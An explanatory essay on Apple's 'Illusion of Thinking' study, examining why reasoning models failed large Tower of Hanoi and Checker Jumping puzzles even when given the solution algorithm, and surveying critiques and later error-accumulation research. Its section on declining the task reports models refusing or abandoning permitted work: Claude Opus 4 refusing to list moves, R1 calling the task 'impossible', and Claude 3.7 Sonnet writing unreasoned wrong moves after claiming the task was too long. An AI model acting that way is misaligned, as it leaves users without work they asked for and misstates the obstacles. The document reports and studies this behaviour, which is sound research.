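# Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help

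## What happened when the models were given the algorithm?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate text, called its "thinking", before it answers. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the thinking uses up tokens just as the answer does. Early examples of reasoning models are OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Such models score well on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and in June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a study of how far that ability extends when a problem keeps the same rules but grows in size.

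Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models become less accurate as puzzles grow, until their accuracy falls to about zero, and that writing the solution procedure into the prompt did not help. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

### The puzzles

"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles instead of the usual benchmarks because a model may have seen a published test problem, or its answer, during training. The paper found a hint of this in an American mathematics competition, where models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones even though human contestants did better. With a puzzle, an experimenter can increase the size, N, without changing the rules, and a short program can check every move.

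The study uses four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row on either side of one empty space and must swap places by sliding forward into the space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a required order, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

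The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that matters most for what follows, has three pegs. All N disks start on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. A player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves. The player must move the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk across, and then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31, seven take 127, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. No single move becomes harder as N rises, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

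### Setup and scoring

Most of the experiments compare a reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base. They test Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compare DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its standard model, V3. The authors chose these models because Anthropic and DeepSeek let users see the thinking text. OpenAI does not, so its o3-mini appears only in experiments that measure just final accuracy.

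Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size of each puzzle, and filtered out responses that ignored the requested format. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. All the models wrote out every move in the answer without running code or using other tools. When critics later asked why, Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably present in the training data, so a model that ran one would reveal little about its own reasoning. They compared the test to a mathematics exam that requires integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student can reach it.

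A simulator, a small program that tracks the position, then checked the answer move by move. It accepted solutions longer than the minimum, but a single illegal move failed the whole answer, and the simulator logged where the first one occurred (the first-failure move). This standard is strict, and it gets stricter as solutions get longer. Even with a very small per-move error rate (the chance that any one move is wrong), a list of 255 moves is more likely to contain an error than a list of 7.

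Under these conditions, every reasoning model in the study fell to about zero accuracy past a certain N, which differed by model and puzzle. The authors call this collapse. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at about N = 7 or 8. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less thinking text as the puzzles got larger, though most were well short of their token limit.

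### The supplied algorithm

A model could collapse because it fails to work out the steps that solve the puzzle (planning) or because it fails to carry out steps it already has (execution). To separate the two, "The Illusion of Thinking" reran the Tower of Hanoi with the solution algorithm added to the ordinary prompt. The algorithm was a page of pseudocode, which mixes code and plain English.

The procedure, named Solve, takes a number of disks, n, and gives each peg a role: source, target or spare. If n is 1, it moves the top disk from the source to the target and stops. If n is larger, it does three things in order:

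1. run Solve on the n − 1 smaller disks, to bring them from the source to the spare peg;
2. move the one disk left over from the source to the target;
3. run Solve on the n − 1 smaller disks again, to bring them from the spare peg to the target.

The procedure is recursive, calling itself on a smaller stack until only one disk remains. Shin (2025) reproduces the starting call as Solve(n, 0, 2, 1, moves) in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal-club review that borrows the paper's title. With the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2, this call moves n disks from peg 0 to peg 2, using peg 1 as the spare, and adds each move to a list.

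For N = 3, the starting call first moves disks 1 and 2 to peg 1. This is a two-disk problem with peg 2 as the spare, and solving it takes moves 1 to 3 below. Move 4 takes disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2. The last three moves bring disks 1 and 2 from peg 1 to peg 2, with peg 0 as the spare.

| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
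| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Following the algorithm requires bookkeeping, but no search or clever choices. The pegs change roles with each call, and a model working through eight disks may have eight calls open at once, each waiting for a smaller one to finish. The pseudocode identifies the moving disk only as the top disk on the source peg, with a note to keep track of which disk that is. This tracking is unnecessary, because the disk that a call for n disks moves directly is always disk n, but the model has to notice this on its own.

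The models received a procedure, though some accounts of the experiment, including Shin's, say they received the exact solution. The solution for eight disks is a list of 255 moves, and the models still had to produce all of them.

The prompt's wording also matters, because its last line, which begins "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", permits the model to follow the procedure without requiring it. Shin calls this a subtle but potentially important distinction. A model that read the pseudocode and then approached the puzzle in its usual way would score the same as before. "The Illusion of Thinking" does not report how often the models followed the procedure.

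The ordinary prompt, without the algorithm, already contains a solved example with three disks, whose seven moves are exactly those in the table. So the experiment tests the effect of adding the general procedure to a prompt that already has the rules and one worked solution.

### The results

"The Illusion of Thinking" plots accuracy against N with and without the supplied algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, it does this for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), a critique by three researchers at Pfizer, also identifies these as the models in this test.

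Under the ordinary prompt, Claude's accuracy was a little below 80% at seven disks and close to zero at eight. These values are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reading of the paper's plotted curve, given in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. With the pseudocode in the prompt, Claude collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks under the ordinary prompt and collapsed at nine. With the algorithm, R1's accuracy also fell at about the same point.

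Shojaee and colleagues state in their main text that supplying the algorithm does not improve performance, while their appendix says more mildly that the models' behaviour "does not change that much". In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, a critical reading of the paper, the software engineer Goedecke (2025) did see a small gain in the plots, where a reasoning model managed one more disk with the algorithm than without it, but did not consider the effect substantial. The gain is larger when counted in moves, since going from seven disks to eight, for example, requires 255 correct moves instead of 127.

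A single step is also hard to distinguish from chance with so few attempts. A model that solved one puzzle in ten at some size would still fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time. Sometimes there were apparently even fewer usable attempts, since 25 attempts can only give multiples of 4%, and R1's figure of 18.2% matches 4 successes in 22. The data can therefore rule out the dramatic benefit one might expect if the models had lacked only a method, but not a modest benefit.

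The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported this test only for the Tower of Hanoi. Critics objected that the puzzle's recursive solution is so well known that the models had probably memorised it, so the pseudocode gave them no new information. The revision of late 2025 added the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, using pseudocode for a search by trial and backtracking. It reported no meaningful improvement there either. The revision also reduced the maximum number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from 20 to 12, in response to the complaint that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit.

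### What the authors inferred

Shojaee and colleagues had expected the algorithm to help, because finding a solution from scratch should take far more computation than following one. A solver without a method has to try moves, check where they lead and abandon those that fail. If that search were what defeated the models at eight disks, a prompt that made it unnecessary should have let them solve larger puzzles. But the models still collapsed at roughly the same point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the weakness is not only in discovering a strategy. In their view, the models also do not reliably carry out a long sequence of exact steps or verify each one. In the abstract, they more bluntly describe a limitation in "exact computation". They are more tentative in the section that reports the experiment, which is headed "Open Questions". There they end their discussion of the algorithm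 test by calling for more research into how far such models can manipulate symbols.

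## Did the models already know the algorithm?

Critics including Goedecke thought the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, because it appears many times in their training data. On this view, the unchanged scores were to be expected.

Goedecke made a similar complaint about the choice of puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had avoided benchmarks partly because models might have memorised the answers, but the solutions to famous puzzles are in the training data too. Enlarging a puzzle gives some protection against memorised answers, because each extra disk requires a new, longer list of moves, but it doesn't protect against a memorised method.

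### Signs of prior knowledge

The paper's appendix contains evidence for Goedecke's objection. It includes part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking text on the two-disk puzzle, which takes three moves. Shojaee and colleagues annotated this sample to show that Claude finds the answer almost at once and then repeats it six more times. Claude begins by calling the puzzle a classic with "a well-known solution algorithm" and gives the formula for the minimum number of moves. During the last repetition, it writes out the algorithm for any number of disks, in the same three steps as the supplied pseudocode. Nothing in the sample suggests that Claude was copying the algorithm from the prompt.

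The models fail at sizes far larger than two disks, but DeepSeek-R1 showed the same knowledge at ten. When Goedecke tried some of the paper's prompts on R1, its thinking text began by stating that the classic solution is recursive and takes 1,023 moves. R1 then declined to write out all the moves, which is a different explanation for its failure. These are single samples, but they cover both models in the Tower of Hanoi test.

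A more direct test of whether a model knows the algorithm is to ask for it as a program. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, reported doing this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The prompt asked for a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy", with answers of under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move.

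Lawsen gave no success rates or number of trials, and noted that the budget had not allowed enough trials for firm statistics. The test is also easier than the 15 disks make it look, because the same few lines of code solve three disks or 15, with only the number in the call changed. High accuracy on this test shows that the models can write down the recursion, but it doesn't measure how well they would write out the moves for a larger puzzle themselves.

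ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), a blog post from the same week, credits the comment to Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and "C. Opus" of Anthropic, which was the company's language model Claude Opus. Lawsen supplied the main idea and ran the experiments. Lawsen later removed the model's name because the preprint server does not allow a model as an author, but thanked it for "doing the bulk of the writing".

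After the comment spread widely online, Lawsen said it had been a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire", though Kellogg thought it pointed out real problems in Apple's paper. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen described it as full of errors. One was an arithmetical error in the first version, which gave five tokens per move as its assumption but used ten in its formulas.

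The claim that models can write the program does not depend on the joke, which is weak evidence without trial counts. Goedecke was confident that reasoning models can write Python code for the ten-disk puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues come close to granting his premise when they explain that they did not allow tools because the training data probably contain standard programs for the puzzles.

If the models already knew the algorithm, the Tower of Hanoi test compared two versions of the same condition, so it is a poor measure of how much an algorithm helps. But a model that knows the method and still gets eight disks wrong must be failing for some other reason than lacking a method. For this puzzle, then, Goedecke's objection is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the weakness is not only in discovering a strategy. The objection mainly makes the result unsurprising, because supplying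 the algorithm gave the models no new help.

### The Checker Jumping reply

Goedecke later added a note to the post saying that the best counterargument was that it had focused too much on the Tower of Hanoi. The models had failed earlier on other puzzles, which need fewer moves. Shojaee and colleagues made a related argument in their revised paper. They reasoned that if pseudocode had been useless only because the models already knew it, it should clearly help on a less familiar puzzle. They chose Checker Jumping, which takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves with N checkers of each colour, or 15 moves for three and 24 for four. The pseudocode did not meaningfully improve performance there either, and they concluded that the limitation is general.

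It is uncertain how unfamiliar the puzzle was. Shojaee and colleagues say only that it "appears" less familiar, and their remark about standard programs in the training data applies to all four puzzles.

A bigger problem with the pseudocode is that, on a plain reading of the appendix, the two supplied procedures do different jobs. The Tower of Hanoi procedure determines every move, whereas the Checker Jumping procedure is a search. It goes through the checkers from left to right, trying to move each one forward one space and then two. After a legal move, it starts again from the new position. If it gets stuck, it takes back the last move and tries the next possibility. A helper function called TryMove is supposed to handle much of this, but the pseudocode does not define it. The model just gets a note to use backtracking and check moves against the rules.

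A small case shows how much work this leaves. With two checkers of each colour, the row starts as R R _ B B, where the underscore is the empty space. The search first slides a red checker forward, a correct move that gives R _ R B B. It then slides the other red checker up behind the first, which gives _ R R B B and leaves no checker able to move. The search has to take that move back and jump a blue checker over a red one instead. It makes 14 moves and takes back six before it reaches the goal, and the procedure doesn't indicate in advance which eight moves will solve the puzzle.

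The model therefore still had to find the solution, which a supplied algorithm should make unnecessary. Shojaee and colleagues write that the model "only needs to execute the prescribed steps". That is true of the Tower of Hanoi, but it is true of Checker Jumping only if the steps include the search. A model that carried out the search without a mistake would eventually solve the puzzle, so the result is some evidence of weak execution. But the search is longer and messier than the list of moves it produces, and a model that used the pseudocode only as a rough guide could also have failed by choosing bad moves.

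Checker Jumping does have a procedure more like the one for the Tower of Hanoi. Each colour has at most one legal move at any time, so the colour is enough to identify the move. If the checker beside the gap on red's side is red, it can slide in. If it is blue, only a red checker directly behind it can jump in. The same holds for blue in the other direction. For three checkers of each colour, the solution is to move red once, blue twice, red three times, blue three times, red three times, blue twice and red once. With N checkers of each colour, the colours alternate in runs that grow from one move to N, stay at N for three runs, and shrink back to one.

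Giving the model this rule would have tested execution on a less familiar puzzle without requiring search. Neither of the paper's two algorithm tests does that, so the Checker Jumping result does not answer Goedecke's objection.

### Does a correct program show understanding?

It is unclear whether a model understands a puzzle if it can write a correct program to solve it but cannot list the moves. Lawsen ends the comment by asking whether such tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing". Shojaee and colleagues disagree, arguing that access to tools makes AI systems more helpful and raises their scores without improving their reasoning.

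Besides their comparison with a calculus exam done by hand, Shojaee and colleagues cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones. The replies seem fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of the conversation. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a system could likewise use tools effectively without understanding the problem. They also doubt that a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code or coordinate several tools.

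The Chinese room is an awkward example for Shojaee and colleagues, because the person in the room follows rules perfectly without understanding anything. If that is possible, a model's success or failure at turning the pseudocode into 255 correct moves does not settle whether it understands the puzzle. The argument about complex code is easier to test, but a Tower of Hanoi program is a poor test of it because a model may have memorised one. Shojaee and colleagues suggest a better case when they allow that tools become valuable where the program is unknown and a model has to work it out.

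Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, went further in a message to Marcus, quoted in Communications of the ACM. He pointed to the algorithm test, in which "all it has to do is follow the steps". He said the problem was that the models' thoughts revealed a process that is "not logical and intelligent", rather than that the models have limits, since people have limits too. The two-disk sample offers some support, since repeating a three-move answer six times is inefficient. But in the same sample Claude also states the general algorithm and applies it correctly, which does not fit Mirzadeh's description.

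Marcus acknowledged that many people would also make mistakes with eight disks, which he considered a weakness in the paper. But he does not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should share this failing. People invented calculators and computers to do long, tedious computations reliably, and he thinks an AGI should combine that reliability with human adaptability. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which should not limit a machine with gigabytes of it.

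This argument is about what an AGI should be able to do, and it does not settle whether the models can reason. It also seems to allow for tools, since a language model that writes and runs a program can draw on the computer's reliability. Marcus granted that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing Python code, but objected that even this does not work reliably.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has also criticised claims about reasoning models, but took a milder view of this result. Kambhampati told Marcus that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer", and that they learn to approximate how an algorithm unfolds over longer and longer stretches of text. An approximation might be good enough for the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle but not for the 255 moves of an eight-disk one. On this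 account, a model's success on small puzzles can be real even if it fails on large ones.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, objected to drawing conclusions about reasoning in general from the puzzles. Chan accepted for the sake of argument that language models cannot carry out thousands of steps by hand without error, but said this was very different from being unable to reason. According to The Decoder, Chan took the models' ability to explain their approach and write a program for the puzzle as a sign that they had a working understanding of it. Chan also asked why a discussion of AGI should consider the language model alone, when ordinary chatbot apps already give it a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs.

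In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the software developer Willison (2025) cared whether language models are useful and had little interest in whether they lead to AGI. Willison found them useful, especially with tools, whether or not they can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus answered that their usefulness is no reason to leave claims of imminent AGI unchallenged.

Chan's distinction fits the evidence best. If Lawsen's test is right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a program for 15 disks even though it could almost never list the moves for eight. Its failure to list the moves therefore does not show that it misunderstood the puzzle. But it had probably seen the method many times, so the program is not evidence that it could have worked out the method itself.

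AI systems have since solved problems that nobody had solved before. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of algebraic computation. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, software that checks every step. The proofs are strong evidence against a general barrier to reasoning, but they do not measure how many steps a model can carry out by hand before it makes a mistake.

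## Why do models fail to carry out steps they have been given?

In the Tower of Hanoi test, the models had a correct procedure in the prompt and had probably also learned it in training, yet still failed at eight or nine disks. Critics and later researchers have offered three explanations. The models may decline to write out so many moves, or run out of room for them. They may make small errors at a steady rate, so that a long list almost always contains one. Or errors may become more frequent as the text gets longer.

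### Declining the task or running out of room

Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output. With nine or more disks, Claude wrote that listing the moves by hand would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly refused to attempt the list. Chan suspected that training was the cause, since it rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing correct code, but rarely for carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps.

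Goedecke reported a similar ten-disk attempt by DeepSeek-R1. R1 wrote that generating all the moves manually was "impossible", then looked for a shortcut and found none. With fewer disks, it wrote that the work would be tedious but did it anyway. Goedecke concluded that beyond eight or nine disks the puzzle no longer tests whether a model can follow the procedure, because the model is trying to avoid following it. This would also explain why the thinking text gets shorter on the largest puzzles. But Goedecke had no access to other models' thinking text, and offered to concede the point if they behaved differently.

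If models give up because the answer is long, supplying the algorithm should make no difference, since it doesn't shorten the answer. This explanation fits Apple's result well.

Running out of tokens is easier to rule out as a cause. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for 12. It exceeds the limit of 64,000 only at 13 disks, where it takes about 82,000. A model could write out the eight-disk solution 25 times within the limit. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapse well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues made the same point in reply to their critics, and added that the first illegal move usually comes long before the end of the list. This rules out the possibility that the limit cut short a correct list, but not the behaviour Chan saw, because a list written without reasoning could easily go wrong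 early.

In *Lost in Context* (2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues measured how common this behaviour is. They gave six reasoning models Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all within the models' token limits. They then used a panel of language models to check whether each model's reasoning contained a claim that the task was too long or too large for it. The table gives the share of each model's failures that came with such a claim.

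| Model | Failures with a claim that the task was too long |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test have the two highest figures, and both declined nearly all of the largest puzzles. The other four models mostly failed after a real attempt. Refusals also occur outside this puzzle. *AlgBench* (2026), a study of how well reasoning models understand algorithms, has an error category for them called "Execution Unwillingness".

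A model that claims a task is too long might have failed even if it had tried. Igbinedion and colleagues compared attempts while controlling for the model and the number of disks, and found accuracy about 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a claim. That gap is much smaller than Claude's fall from almost 80% at seven disks to almost zero at eight. It is also only a correlation, since a model that is already losing track may be more likely to make that claim.

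In a more informative experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, on correct reasoning that contained no claims about length. At seven disks, a size missing from the training data, the rate of such claims fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem out of 30. So reluctance was not the main obstacle, at least for this model.

Reluctance probably explains many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and R1's failures at nine or more disks. It explains Claude's collapse at eight disks less well, because Chan reported reluctance only at nine or more.

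### Small errors that add up

If every move has the same chance e of being wrong, regardless of the moves before it, the chance of a perfect list of M moves is (1 − e)^M. The table compares this formula's predictions for two error rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy under the ordinary prompt.

| Disks | Moves | Success if e = 1% | Success if e = 0.18% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
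| 5 | 31 | 73% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 80% | a little below 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 63% | close to 0% |

No single error rate fits all three rows. A rate of 1% comes close to the result at eight disks, but it would spoil about a quarter of the five-disk answers, which Claude almost always gets right. A rate of 0.18% fits five and seven disks, but at that rate Claude should solve most eight-disk puzzles. Success at eight disks would fall to 4% only if the rate were about 1.25%, seven times the rate that fits seven disks.

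A constant error rate per move would also make accuracy decline gradually instead of collapsing. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so squares the accuracy. A model at 80% would fall to 64% with one more disk, then 41%, then 17%. R1's final drop does fit this pattern, since squaring its 18.2% at eight disks gives about 3%, which could easily show up as zero in 25 attempts.

Some critics blamed the randomness in how language models generate text. At each point, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Over thousands of tokens, the draw will sometimes pick an unlikely and wrong one.

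Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling causes the collapse by running R1 at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse in Tower of Hanoi, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with random sampling. They concluded that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

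The test supports that conclusion, but it does not rule out accumulated errors in general. Temperature zero removes the randomness in sampling, but the computation that produces the probabilities can still contain mistakes. If R1 gets a disk's position wrong and gives the wrong move the highest probability, it will always write that move at temperature zero.

The comparison at eight disks is also weaker than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks. At temperature zero, R1 should give nearly the same answer every time, so repeated attempts provide about as much evidence as one. A model that succeeds 18% of the time would usually fail a single attempt.

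### Errors that become more frequent

If no constant error rate fits, the rate may rise as the model writes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any failure is one of execution.

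Most of the models tested were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without any thinking text, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its tasks by the 15th turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, and changing the temperature did not affect this trend.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits its context, so mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely. Length also reduced accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history. The largest models mostly overcame the effect of length, but not self-conditioning.

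The self-conditioning effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This limits how much self-conditioning can explain about the reasoning models Apple tested. But the comparison is inexact, because the Qwen3 models started each turn with fresh thinking and did not refer back to their earlier answers, while a model writing 255 moves in one answer has to build on what it has just written.

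Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These counts are not directly comparable to numbers of Tower of Hanoi moves, because a model can add numbers in separate groups and combine the totals, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the position left by the previous one.

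In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi. They kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first c moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a model could not recite a memorised solution.

The prompt supplied a rule for finding which disk to move from the number of the move. The model writes the number in binary and counts places from the right until it reaches the first 1. Move 4 is 100 in binary, with its first 1 in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. Move 6 is 110, so the second-smallest moves. The rule isn't recursive, so the model has no open calls to remember, though it still has to know where each disk is. Accuracy nevertheless collapsed as c grew, much as in Apple's experiment.

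Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to errors in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each step of these tasks depends on only a few earlier tokens, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors accumulate over the text. While their total is small, the correct token is still the most probable, but once it passes a threshold, a wrong token becomes more probable.

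From this they derive a formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

The small number r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and γ is the same integral stopped at the second value in the brackets. In words, a is the chance that q random errors, each of a typical size proportional to c, together stay below the threshold.

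For q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r set to give 80% accuracy at 127 moves, the formula gives almost exactly 100% at 31 moves and 33% at 255. With q = 5, accuracy at 255 moves falls to about 12%. This flat stretch followed by a steep drop is closer to Claude's results than any constant error rate, though Claude's drop is more abrupt. Raju and Netrapalli did not test Claude, but they also report that a constant rate fits their data poorly.

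The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in most cases. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow a prescribed digit-by-digit procedure, in a prompt that avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted again.

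The good fit elsewhere is evidence that errors accumulate, but it is weaker evidence for the exact mechanism. A version in which errors grow more slowly with length fitted about as well, and the authors preferred their own version partly because its values of q are easier to interpret.

### One move at a time

If long answers are the problem, models should do better when they handle each move separately. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, tested this in *LEAD* on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They used newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and put the optimal strategy in every prompt. In one condition, the model wrote the whole solution in a single answer. In another, they made a new call to the model for each move and gave it only the rules, the strategy and the current position.

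The models generally did better when they were called once for each move. They could therefore apply the strategy to individual positions more reliably than they could write a full solution, which suggests that the length of the answer was a cause of failure.

The two puzzles differed in where the remaining errors fell. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. Occasional errors like these are easy to correct by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used one call per move and a vote on each move to complete a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves without a mistake. Relatively small models without reasoning training were enough.

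In Checker Jumping, models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini starting at 12 checkers of each colour and to GPT-5.2 at 15. Voting does not help when the most common answer is wrong. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle with one call per move, even with voting. It succeeded in 76% of attempts when Pushkin and Abbé had it predict several moves ahead and compared the overlapping predictions.

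The errors also differed between the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, it mostly chose the right move but then miscopied the board, typically by leaving one R out of a long run of Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent these copying errors, but they did not test it.

Working move by move does not always help. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without thinking, make Tower of Hanoi moves in a simulator that showed the new position after each move. The models' performance collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote a single answer, and they often went round in loops. They had no algorithm in the prompt and saw their full history of moves,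 whereas Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and removed the history. Either difference could explain the opposite results, and Su and colleagues ran each condition only once.

None of these later puzzle experiments measures how much an algorithm helps. Pushkin and Abbé always supplied one, as did Raju and Netrapalli for the Tower of Hanoi. Su and colleagues never did, and Sinha and colleagues always supplied the plan. Of the studies discussed here, only Apple's ran the same puzzle with and without the algorithm, and the models it tested date from early 2025.

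The closest comparison is a multiplication experiment in which Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2, and then multiply the polynomials. The powers of x label each digit with its place, which makes it easier for the model to attend to the right one. With this method, Flash was more accurate than either Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. A supplied procedure can thus improve execution if it helps the model keep track of its work. Apple's pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi gives little such help, since the model must still track the disks itself.

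## Why did the same models do better on some puzzles than on others?

The number of moves in a solution is a poor guide to whether a model can produce it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues found the same mismatch in DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take roughly 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take roughly ten.

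The individual moves in River Crossing must be harder for the model in some way, because small errors that add up cannot explain the difference in results. If "nearly perfect" means 95% of attempts, Claude's per-move error rate on the Tower of Hanoi is about 0.17%, and at that rate it would solve about 98% of puzzles with 11 moves. To solve only one River Crossing attempt in 25, it would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong, a rate about 150 times higher. Errors that become more frequent as the text gets longer can't explain the difference either, because the River Crossing answer is shorter.

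### Where the first errors fall

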